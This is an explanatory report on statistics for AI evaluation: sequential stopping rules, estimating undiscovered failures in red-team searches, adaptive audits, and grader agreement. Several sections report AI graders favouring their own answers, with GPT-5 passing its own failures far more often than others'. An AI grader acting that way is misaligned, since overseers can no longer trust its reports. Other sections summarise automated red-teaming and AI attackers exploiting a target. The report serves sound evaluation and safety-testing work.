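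Unplanned stops are common in AI testing. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how well models read price charts, mentions tests that end because the money runs out or the provider retires the model. Suppose the invented supplier's service breaks down after 150 right answers, when the play money stands at 9.8 units, too little for a pass. When the service returns, the team can continue from 9.8 with new questions if the assistant is still the same version. Another 48 right answers will then complete the pass.

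The tester must fix each bet before seeing the answer and may not drop a bet that lost. The questions must also be independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* places one bet on each group of related items instead of one on each item, and the city would likewise have to place a single bet on ten variations of one resident's message.

The e-process's flexibility tends to make it slower when the tester doesn't know what size of effect to bet on. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 20,000 trials of a teaching method that had no effect, checking the results after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. The ordinary 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of the trials. The e-process spread its bets over many possible effect sizes, most of them far from the truth, and rarely came near its limit. Much of the permitted false-positive risk therefore goes unused, and a team that can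 keep to a schedule will usually finish sooner with group sequential limits.

### Early stopping in AI evaluations

The largest comparison of stopping rules comes from IBM. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, describe six reasons to end an evaluation:

- The difference between two models is statistically significant.
- The difference is too small to matter.
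- The estimate of a model's score is precise enough.
- The score is clearly above or below a threshold.
- A useful result has become unlikely.
- More questions would add little precision.

Researchers tested early stopping by replaying stored results for 206 models that process images and text, drawing the questions in ten different random orders. Stopping once the 95% interval was within ±2.5 points of the score used 20% of the questions. An interval of ±2 points used about 30%, and ±1.5 points about half. Stopping when extra questions added little precision used 56%. In 1,000 comparisons between pairs of leading models, a fixed sample of about 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs. The adaptive method separated 76%, though some of those pairs needed many more questions.

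Arviv and colleagues use Pocock's method, and they list a number of looks fixed in advance among its assumptions. They also write that a user can in principle stop for any reason without losing the statistical guarantees, but this holds only at the planned looks, which the limits already allow for. If a team adds looks or continues past the last one, the guarantee no longer holds. A team that wants the freedom to do either needs an e-process or a similar method.

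They also acknowledge that adaptive tests can end at different points when repeated, which may make results harder to reproduce. In a release review, two teams need to reach the same verdict, even if they stop at different points. If the invented assistant's true error rate is 0.5%, two teams using Wald's test will ask different numbers of questions but disagree on the verdict only about 6% of the time. At 1.1%, they will disagree about half the time. The council has said it can accept either verdict in that range, but it should expect teams to disagree.

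In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely score. Testing ends when the range with a 97% probability of containing the score is less than five points wide. He tried this in nine settings, with three kinds of score and three levels of performance, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. He ran every test to the end and noted where the rule would have stopped it. Stopping there would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

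Pilditch notes that much of that saving depends on the test's design. A test with one trial per question has fewer trials to cut. The rule can also stop too early when the score is near zero, because a run of failures makes the estimate look precise before a rare success appears. The test could then miss a model that completes a dangerous task once in 200 attempts. Pilditch therefore multiplies the width of the range by five when the measured score is below 1%, which delays the stop. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this safeguard, so he tested it separately.

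A Bayesian analysis draws the same conclusion from the same data and starting assumption whatever made the tester stop, so Bayesians argue that the reason for stopping is irrelevant. But this doesn't limit the rate of false passes. Suppose the invented city's team starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and passes the assistant once it is 95% sure that the rate is below 2%. That rule stops one question earlier than the peeking rule described above, so it would also pass an assistant with a 2% error rate about 13% of the time. A Bayesian can answer that such assistants are rare among those that pass, if the starting assumption is right, but a council that has promised residents a 5% limit on false passes can't rely on that. Pilditch acknowledges this gap, reporting a simulation in which ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about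 80% of the time.

*CELEUS* (2026), by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, builds its intervals from e-processes, so they stay valid however often the tester checks the results. To reduce the number of answers that need grading, it uses a smaller model to predict which answers are wrong. It also picks the most informative questions more often and corrects for this uneven sampling. On three large test sets, it reached an interval five points wide with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than a standard e-process. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it needed 3,242 graded answers instead of 8,144, from a pool of 115,700.

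Zhou and colleagues also checked an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which regroups the questions as results come in. On artificial data, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, instead of at most 5%. *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time. The researchers chose the artificial data to expose this weakness, so the error may be smaller elsewhere, but a Cer-Eval user could not detect it.

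*CELEUS* saves on grading, but the model under test still has to answer every question in the pool. This suits a city that spends much more on clerks than on computing. However, the method also allows for the pool itself being a sample, and with the city's 1,600 sealed questions, this alone gives a margin of error of ±3.7 points. Even a margin of ±2.5 points is too wide to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. The headline savings come from tests that need only a rough score, and are likely to be smaller in a release review with strict limits.

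### When a test ends without an answer

A team can stop a test early without affecting its error rates once the remaining data can't change the outcome. Statisticians call this curtailment. The invented emergency test, for example, allows no misses in 2,995 messages, so the system fails at the first miss. The team may still want to finish, because later misses would show whether the problem is confined to one kind of message.

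More often a pass is still possible but unlikely. Medical researchers then estimate the chance that the trial will succeed if it continues, and typically treat a chance below 10% or 20% as grounds for stopping, which they call stopping for futility. An American trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke was planned for 1,400 patients but stopped at its fourth interim analysis, with 1,151 enrolled. Of the patients on the intensive treatment, 20.5% had a good outcome, against 21.6% on the standard one.

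Futility rules don't raise the false-positive rate, because they only remove chances to declare success, but they do make a test more likely to miss a useful treatment. Ciolino and colleagues recommend rules that a committee can overrule. The error calculations must then assume that nobody follows the futility rule, or the extra looks could produce more false positives than planned.

Stopping for futility should normally give an inconclusive verdict. In the emergency test, for example, one miss rules out a pass but doesn't prove a fail. *Sequential Analysis* likewise lists three proper outcomes for a sequential study: rejecting one hypothesis, rejecting the other, or reaching an inconclusive result.

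A test that uses up its budget before reaching a verdict should be reported as inconclusive. If *CELEUS* runs out of questions before its interval is narrow enough, it reports that it didn't reach the target precision. The invented city sets a maximum of 800 questions for its entitlement test, half of the sealed pool, and keeps the rest for a new test after repairs. If Wald's score is still between the limits at question 800, the result is inconclusive, even if the score is −2.9, close to a limit, and the launch is imminent. The maximum can't raise the risk of a false pass or a false fail, since it only turns some late verdicts into inconclusive ones.

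The protocol also has to prevent a team from using an "inconclusive" result to discard a bad score and start again. If the city ran three separate tests of an unacceptable assistant, each with a 5% risk of a false pass, the assistant would have a 14% chance of passing at least one. Abandoning a test when the score looks bad and reporting only the next one raises the risk of a false pass, just as peeking within a single test does. Every test should therefore be recorded when it starts. If the assistant hasn't changed, a later test should continue from the old score, using a method that allows this. If the supplier has repaired the assistant, the score should return to zero and the report should list the earlier attempt.

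## Deciding when to end an open-ended search for failures

When the invented city's team draws 600 enquiries at random, the share of wrong answers estimates how often residents will get one. Red teamers instead choose each attempt based on the result of the last. Suppose a tester finds that the assistant gives the wrong deadline when a message mentions two benefits, and she spends the rest of the hour on variations. If 30 of her 50 attempts succeed, the 60% success rate mostly reflects her decision to stay with that weakness. If she had moved on after the first success and found nothing else, the rate would have been 2%. Neither rate measures how many residents will mention two benefits.

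*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system in which one model writes a test, the system under test responds and another model judges the response. Early rounds cover a list of risks, and later rounds concentrate on categories that have produced failures. This method found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts on every system with results for both methods. The researchers caution that the results don't measure how often failures occur in real use. To decide when to end a search, a team has to estimate how much more it would find by continuing.

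### Common stopping rules

Many searches end when the time or money runs out. A limit of 400 one-hour sessions is easy to plan, and a second team can copy it. But a team using this limit stops after session 400 whether it last found a new type of failure in session 30 or session 399, so reaching the limit is no evidence about which failures remain.

Other teams stop when they have covered a list of risks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) combines a fixed budget of queries with a score for how many of six threat categories the attacks triggered. A list keeps testers from using all their queries on one weakness. But it contains only risks someone thought of, and one successful attack in a category may leave most of that category unexplored.

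A third rule ends the search when new finds become rare. It is common in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when fuzzing reaches fewer than ten new branches of code per 15 minutes. This rule at least responds to the results, but a run with few or no new finds may be luck. If 2% of the city's sessions would still reveal a new type of failure, the next 50 sessions have a 36% chance of revealing none. A long search will probably include such a run by chance at some point, and a team using this rule would then stop too early.

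### Counting what turned up only once

The types of failure that testers have seen exactly once are a better guide to what remains. Suppose the invented city's testers run 400 sessions, and eight types of failure turn up once each, in eight different sessions. Any one session would have revealed something new to a person who had seen the other 399 only if it contained a type that appeared in no other session. That is true of eight sessions in 400, so the chance that the next session reveals a new type is about 2%.

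This is the Good–Turing estimate, and the algebra behind it is short. If a type turns up in any one session with probability p, the chance that it stays hidden for n sessions and appears in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it turns up in exactly one of the n sessions is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up over all types gives:

chance that the next session reveals a new type = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

expected number of types seen once ÷ n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

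The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to 1 for rare types. The estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n, which is a quarter of a percentage point for 400 sessions.

Testers can accidentally lower the estimate of undiscovered failures by repeating a successful attack to confirm it. A failure type seen once is then counted as seen twice, although the repeat reveals nothing about what is still hidden. The team should log confirmation runs separately and leave them out of the count.

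### From code-breaking to software users

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the estimate while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. Ecologists and red teamers have a similar problem, since any survey of a rainforest will miss some of its rare insects.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the ecologists' methods to software testing. In his model, each input is like an insect in a trap, and the path it takes through the program is its species. He argues that the rare species already found hold almost all the information about those still missing. To illustrate this, he ran a fuzzer for a week on a program that reads image files:

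| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen only once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for the next new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

New paths were about nine times rarer after 24 hours of searching than after 12, but judging by the time since the last find, the search had become more productive. Böhme reports that this measure often changes several times a minute, by up to four orders of magnitude.

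A related formula estimates how many types are still missing by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. By this formula, the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach after 12 hours, 98% after a day and 99.7% after a week, so the last six days added very little. In the invented city's 400 sessions, eight types of failure turned up once. If four others turned up twice, about eight more would still be missing (8² ÷ (2 × 4)), and together they would appear in roughly 2% of sessions.

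One input often reveals several new things, and the usual formula then overstates the chance that the next input will reveal something new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which 1,021 pieces of code were each reached by exactly one of 100 runs. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives a "probability" of 10.21. Only three runs reached any of those pieces, so the better estimate is 3%. The city should likewise count the sessions that revealed a type seen in no other session, not the types themselves.

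A fuzzer's next input is a poor guide to what users will encounter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to encounters with faults during a beta test, in which ordinary users try software before its release. The result estimates the share of users who would meet a fault that nobody has seen yet. They argue that this matters more for a release than the number of faults, since ten faults in an obscure menu would affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The method needs a record of every encounter, so public bug archives are unsuitable because they list most faults only once, however many users ran into them.

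The estimate, which the paper calls a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation of a program with 20 equally common faults, samples of 25 encounters gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the average true value of 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of those samples, and in only 57% of samples of 50 encounters, so a developer who treated it as a ceiling would be wrong nearly half the time.

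Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and point to methods for bounding the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives one such bound, which holds for any mix of common and rare types. With 400 sessions and 95% confidence, it puts the true value within 26 percentage points of the estimate, so the invented city's 2% could be as high as 28%. The real error is probably far smaller, but the team can't get a useful 95% limit from this bound.

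The estimate also applies to only one version of the software. If the invented assistant refuses every question about shared tenancies, testers can't find out whether it would answer them correctly until developers fix the refusals. The fixed version may then fail in ways that the earlier sessions could not have revealed.

### Searching first, then counting

An estimate of 2% exceeds the 1% limit in the invented city's search criterion, and it has no usable confidence limit. The team therefore uses the estimate to guide the search and a separate count to reach the verdict.

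After the 400 sessions, developers repair the faults and the team freezes its list of known failure types. Testers then run 299 fresh sessions on the repaired assistant, and none reveals a new type. The formula used for the emergency test then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sessions with that kind of tester would reveal a new type.

This outcome would be surprising if the developers had patched only the failures that testers found. The undiscovered types would remain, and if they caused failures in 2% of sessions, the assistant would have about a 0.2% chance of completing 299 sessions without one. A broader repair, such as rewriting the instructions on deadlines, may also remove related faults that nobody has found.

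*ARES* (2026) describes an automated cycle of attack and repair. After one round of repairs, the share of attacks that exposed a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The remaining failures were of a different kind, often involving complex reasoning or ambiguous requests. The researchers argue that eliminating them would typically make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

The city can save effort by running more search sessions after a repair and starting the count only when the new estimate is well below 1%. Even with a true rate of 0.5%, the assistant has only a 22% chance of completing the count without a new type of failure. If one appears, the upper limit rises to about 1.6% and the assistant fails the criterion. The developers then repair the fault, and the next count starts from zero.

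The team must also decide in advance when each count begins. If it could declare success after any 299 consecutive sessions without a failure in an endless search, an assistant with a 1% failure rate would eventually pass. During the count, each session is one trial under Kaur's rule for adaptive attacks. Testers may share notes during the search but should work separately during the count.

### When the searchers learn

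The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of finding each type of failure stays the same from session to session. Testers who learn from earlier finds break this assumption, as do greybox fuzzers, which use feedback from the program to choose their next inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators made for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk that remains after a greybox search, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

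Better estimators exist, but they aren't yet precise. Lee and Böhme tested three on eight programs with greybox fuzzing. One was too low by at least two orders of magnitude on every program. The other two were too high by between one and two orders of magnitude on average. An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, but before a release that is usually less harmful than an estimate that is too low. For human testers who share notes, the city's 2% may well be too low, which is another reason to rely on the separate count.

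Learning can also make a search narrower. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which an automated attacker's attempts lost 37% to 39% of their variety by round 12, while its success rate stayed above the starting level. The loss was smaller after the researchers controlled for the length of the attempts. If testers narrow their search in this way, they may keep finding the same failures and fewer new ones, which lowers the estimate even though the assistant is no safer.

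### What an adaptive audit can prove

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study what an auditor can conclude when earlier results guide the choice of each case and the decision to stop. They test two competing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that its performance stays above a threshold in every group that makes up at least a certain share of inputs, which they set at 5% in their experiments. The auditor's hypothesis is that their search strategy will find a failing group within a fixed budget of observations. The auditor tests each hypothesis with an e-process, a betting-based method that allows unplanned stopping. If the model's hypothesis is rejected, the auditor concludes that the system has a failing group. If the auditor's hypothesis is rejected, the system has passed this particular audit.

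Finding a failure is stronger evidence than searching and finding none. Suppose the invented city allows at most 15% wrong answers in any group that sends at least 5% of enquiries. A tester suspects a problem with joint tenants, draws ten of their questions at random and finds five wrong answers. An assistant within the limit would get five or more wrong only about 1% of the time, whatever the tester's reason for picking joint tenants. If all ten answers are right, the assistant may still exceed the limit for students or pensioners.

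A pass shows that the system has no failing group only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find one eventually whenever one exists. Random sampling with a suitable model of where the errors lie can meet this condition, as can methods that divide their effort between suspicious and unexplored groups. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Real audits have limited budgets, so this proof doesn't guarantee that a system that passes one has no failing group. They also prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has spent the budget, because the last few observations might still reveal a failing group.

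One experiment used 448 advanced science questions and simulated models that did badly in chemistry. An auditor that knew the weak spot could prove the failure after 15 to 25 answers. An adaptive auditor, which had to learn where the errors were, detected the failures more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. The fixed-plan auditors often passed the faulty models. Those passes were formally correct, since these auditors' strategies would not have found the weakness, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the models were robust. When a model had no weak spot, the better auditors needed more answers before they could declare a pass.

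The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned from the text to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

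Zhou and colleagues report that an audit can sometimes reach a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 observations. This works for large weaknesses in common groups, but testing the invented city's emergency limit of 0.1% takes thousands of messages. An auditor who writes the questions needs to word the conclusion carefully, because the result applies to that mix of questions, which may differ from what users ask.

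### Different searchers and new attacks

Böhme's estimates cover only the inputs that a given fuzzer can generate. He compares the fuzzer to an ecologist's net, which can't catch insects smaller than its mesh. Similarly, if none of the invented city's testers speaks Somali, 299 clean sessions are no evidence about attacks in Somali.

Searchers with the same task can differ widely. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) analyses 400 attacks by AI models on one vulnerable target. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs but never reused stolen login details, so it could miss attacks that depend on them. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56% of its runs but took 98 different paths in 100 attempts. At least 96 of those paths must have occurred only once, so by the Good–Turing estimate its next run would almost certainly take a new path. A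 team that chose its attacker by success rate alone would give up much of that variety.

The number of testers matters as well as their skill. If five testers ran all 299 of the city's sessions, the result describes those five. To extend it to other testers with similar training, the team has to allow for personal habits, as it does for test messages that come in families. With a correlation of 0.05 between sessions by the same person, the 299 sessions carry about as much information as 76 independent ones and support a limit no lower than about 4%. The city could recruit more testers and give each fewer sessions.

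A new attack method makes the old estimate obsolete, because failures that were almost impossible to find may become easy to find. The protocol should record the testers' skills, languages, tools and level of access, and list the events that will reopen the search. If someone publishes a new way to attack language models the week before launch, the city can't count its earlier sessions as evidence that the system resists it. The city needs new sessions using that method, and 100 sessions without a failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 3%.

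## Getting graders and reviewers to agree

The invented city's 299 sessions count as clean only because testers judged that none contained a new type of failure. Other counts in the review also depend on what someone judged to be a failure. Written procedures let other people check those judgements, but may not improve them. Psychologists and doctors have tested directly whether they do, with mixed results.

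### Do written procedures beat judgement?

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health or behaviour with those of a formula or fixed rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. In the few direct comparisons on medical diagnosis, however, rules have rarely beaten doctors. The pooled studies compared ways of turning known facts into a prediction, so they support fixing a review's decision rule in advance, but they don't show that a rule can choose which facts to collect.

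Experts also disagree with each other more than their managers think. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a "noise audit" in which about 70 professionals at one financial firm and 50 at another spent half a day putting a dollar figure on the same two to four realistic cases, without knowing that the study was about consistency. Two randomly chosen colleagues differed by an average of 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. Managers had expected 5% to 10%, and experienced staff disagreed about as much as the rest. *How noisy is your company* (strategy+business) reports a similar audit at an insurance company, where the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters settling the same claim.

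Although a noise audit doesn't show who is right, it can be done without knowing the correct answer. The invented city can therefore give ten of last year's enquiries to all its clerks and see how far their replies differ before writing an answer key.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a written procedure in operating theatres. It compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist with 3,955 patients afterwards. Staff confirm the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

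*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant benefit at 101 hospitals. It compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so there may have been a modest benefit, but deaths were not nearly halved as they were at the eight hospitals.

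The two groups of hospitals introduced the checklist differently. Haynes and colleagues required a local leader and management support at each hospital, pointed out where its practice fell short, and helped to train the staff. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist. They reported using it in nearly all operations, but such reports can be unreliable. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 operations in Copenhagen with video recordings. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the videos showed that they had completed 47%.

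Ontario's hospitals also had less room for improvement. Even among the eight original hospitals, deaths at the four in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The original study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no control group. At one hospital, staff took all six tracked safety measures for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain that, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

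Two randomised trials offer some support, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. In a trial of 700 patients in India, the checklist reduced deaths but not total complications. In a Norwegian trial of 4,475, it reduced complications, but the researchers had excluded the quarter of checklist operations in which staff didn't follow it.

A checklist probably helps when it changes what people do, and a ticked box is poor evidence that it has. The invented city's review form therefore requires two separate files of grades, each with the time of every entry, instead of asking whether the two graders worked independently.

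### Writing a grading guide

A grading guide turns a criterion into conditions that a grader can observe in the reply. "Did the assistant take the emergency seriously?" leaves graders to apply their own standards. The emergency criterion's two conditions, the emergency team's number and an instruction to call that day, are easier to check. Even they leave doubtful cases, so the invented city's guide settles some of them with examples:

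| Reply | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right number and "ring them this afternoon" | Pass | It meets both conditions |
| The right number and "ring as soon as you can" | Fail | A resident could wait until Monday |
| "Call today", with two digits of the number swapped | Fail | The resident can't reach the team |
| The right number and "call today", below four paragraphs about paperwork | Pass, with a note | The criterion doesn't cover layout, but the hazard list may need to |

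Gaps in the grading guide can cause most of the disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three human examiners and three AI models mark the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. By one measure, the models agreed with each other about twice as well as the humans did. Most of that difference came from three answers on a point the marking rules didn't cover. On the other 12, the two panels were about equally consistent.

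A pilot round helps find such gaps before the test. In the Copenhagen study, three observers first rated five operations separately and discussed every difference. The invented city's two graders do the same with 40 replies from the tuning set, rewrite the guide wherever they disagreed, and try it on another 40. They then freeze the guide. If they have to change it because of a later case, they regrade all the replies the change could affect.

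During the test, the two graders work separately. The team hides version names and mixes in replies from an older version so that the graders don't know which version of the assistant wrote a reply. Otherwise, a clerk who has heard that the supplier fixed the deadline errors may grade the next batch more generously.

The protocol also needs a rule for when one grader passes a reply and the other fails it. In the city's review, a third person decides, using the reply and the guide but not the two grades. If the guide doesn't settle the matter, the reply fails. The team keeps all the original grades, because they show how often the guide left room for doubt.

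### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the invented city's two graders mark 200 transcripts, with these results:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First grader passes | 170 | 8 | 178 |
| First grader fails | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

They agree on 184 transcripts, or 92%, which sounds reassuring. But each of them passes 89% of the transcripts, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. Both would pass the same transcript 79.2% of the time (0.89 × 0.89) and both would fail it 1.2% of the time (0.11 × 0.11), for a total of 80.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders cover:

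kappa = (0.92 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call values from about 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and those from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial. With only 200 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.4 to 0.8.

Raw agreement is misleading when failures are rare because most of it comes from easy passes. If the second grader had passed every transcript without reading it, the two graders would still have agreed 89% of the time, but kappa would be zero. Of the 30 transcripts that at least one grader failed, both failed only 14. The failure rate is 7% if both graders must fail a transcript and 15% if one is enough, so the rule for handling disagreements could determine whether the system passes the review.

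Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If both graders passed 190 transcripts, both failed two, and each failed four that the other passed, raw agreement would rise to 96% but kappa would fall to about 0.31. At the error rates the city hopes for, a random sample contains too few failures to measure agreement on them. The team should add replies from a weaker assistant to the agreement check and report the four counts as well as kappa.

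Setting a minimum kappa is hard because experts may not reach a demanding standard themselves. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a product evaluation, set minimum agreement levels of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance as a condition for trusting an AI grader. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and works for any number of graders. The human experts reached only 0.53 on whether an answer stated a given claim and 0.49 on a three-way label.

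Agreement also varies with what is being graded. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on one quality of the replies and 0.40 on another. If the city's graders can't agree on a criterion after two pilot rounds, the team should rewrite the criterion before lowering the standard.

### AI models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of replies overnight, but how well it matches experts depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which AI graders agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Across ten studies that reported kappa, the median was 0.78. The definition of agreement can matter as much as the grader. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

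A grader's overall agreement with humans can hide poor agreement on a single criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models graded replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their overall kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The invented city should therefore check a grader separately on each criterion.

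AI graders sometimes agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In the Redpine evaluation, the average kappa was 0.59 between Claude Sonnet 5 and an expert, and 0.48 between two experts. The evaluators attribute this partly to disagreement among the experts and don't conclude that the model is the better judge.

Models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked the same answer. The answer's quality can't explain the difference, because the rankings being compared are of the same answer. All eight models showed the bias even though the researchers had hidden which model wrote each answer, and revealing the names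 slightly reduced it. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was about half as large.

Graders can still favor their own output when yes-or-no conditions replace rankings. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on coding tasks and instructions such as "no commas", where a program can check the right answer. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Other graders showed much less bias, and a few showed none.

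On the medical test HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points. Criteria about emergency referrals and criteria that describe something a reply should not do were among the most prone to it. Using a panel of models from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. However, Pombal and colleagues had to use a majority vote of five models as the reference on HealthBench, so those results don't show how the graders compare with doctors.

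For the city's emergency criterion, a simple program can check whether the reply includes the phone number. The guide should state what the reply must contain rather than what it must avoid. If an AI model grades the rest, it should come from a different model family than the assistant.

Graders can also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the grading prompt's wording and the order of the answers among their systematic errors. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some graders gave long answers high scores even when they belonged to unrelated questions. The city can write its grading prompt in three ways, run all three on the tuning replies and inspect every grade that changes. It then specifies one prompt and one dated version of the grader in the protocol.

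### Correcting the result for grader error

A human-marked sample shows how often an AI grader errs in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two rates to correct the raw score. For the city's entitlement test, the catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. The correction is then:

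true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If the assistant's true error rate is an acceptable 0.5%, the grader will flag about 2.4% of its answers, and the assistant would look unacceptable without a correction. With the exact rates, the formula recovers the 0.5%.

The city doesn't know the exact rates, however. If clerks check 200 right answers and the grader flagged four of them, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.5% and 5%. The corrected error rate could then be between zero and about 2%, a range that includes both the acceptable and the unacceptable rate. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They also show how to narrow it by choosing how many right and wrong answers people mark. In one of their examples, about 200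 human-marked answers still leave an interval ten points wide. An interval that wide may be good enough for ranking chatbots, but not for enforcing a 2% limit.

When failures are rare, having people check everything the AI grader flags works better. In a test of 600 questions, this means checking about 15 answers. The flagged answers should be mixed with unflagged ones, or the checkers may start to assume that most flags are false alarms. Checking the flags removes most false alarms but does not catch the failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses 10% of wrong answers, an assistant with a true error rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 1.8%, and its chance of passing with at most six errors in 600 rises from 4.4% to about 8.5%.

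Missed failures affect the emergency test in the same way. If graders overlook 20% of missed emergencies, an assistant with a miss rate of 0.1% will show only 0.08%. Putting that figure into the zero-failure formula raises the number of clean trials needed for a pass from 2,995 to 3,744:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.001 × 0.8) ≈ 3,744

The team also has to estimate the 20% miss rate. It can mix 100 known failures, such as replies from a deliberately broken assistant, into the set being graded and count how many the graders catch. If they catch 80, the true catch rate could still be as low as 71%. Allowing for that while keeping the overall risk of a false pass at 5% takes about 5,200 clean trials. The team needs even more if the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones.

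Improving the grading may take less work than writing more messages. If two graders each overlook 20% of failures, independently of each other, together they would overlook 4%, and the test would need about 3,120 clean trials. But graders, like separately written programs, will probably miss some of the same failures. Reviewers can use the planted failures to measure how many both graders miss.

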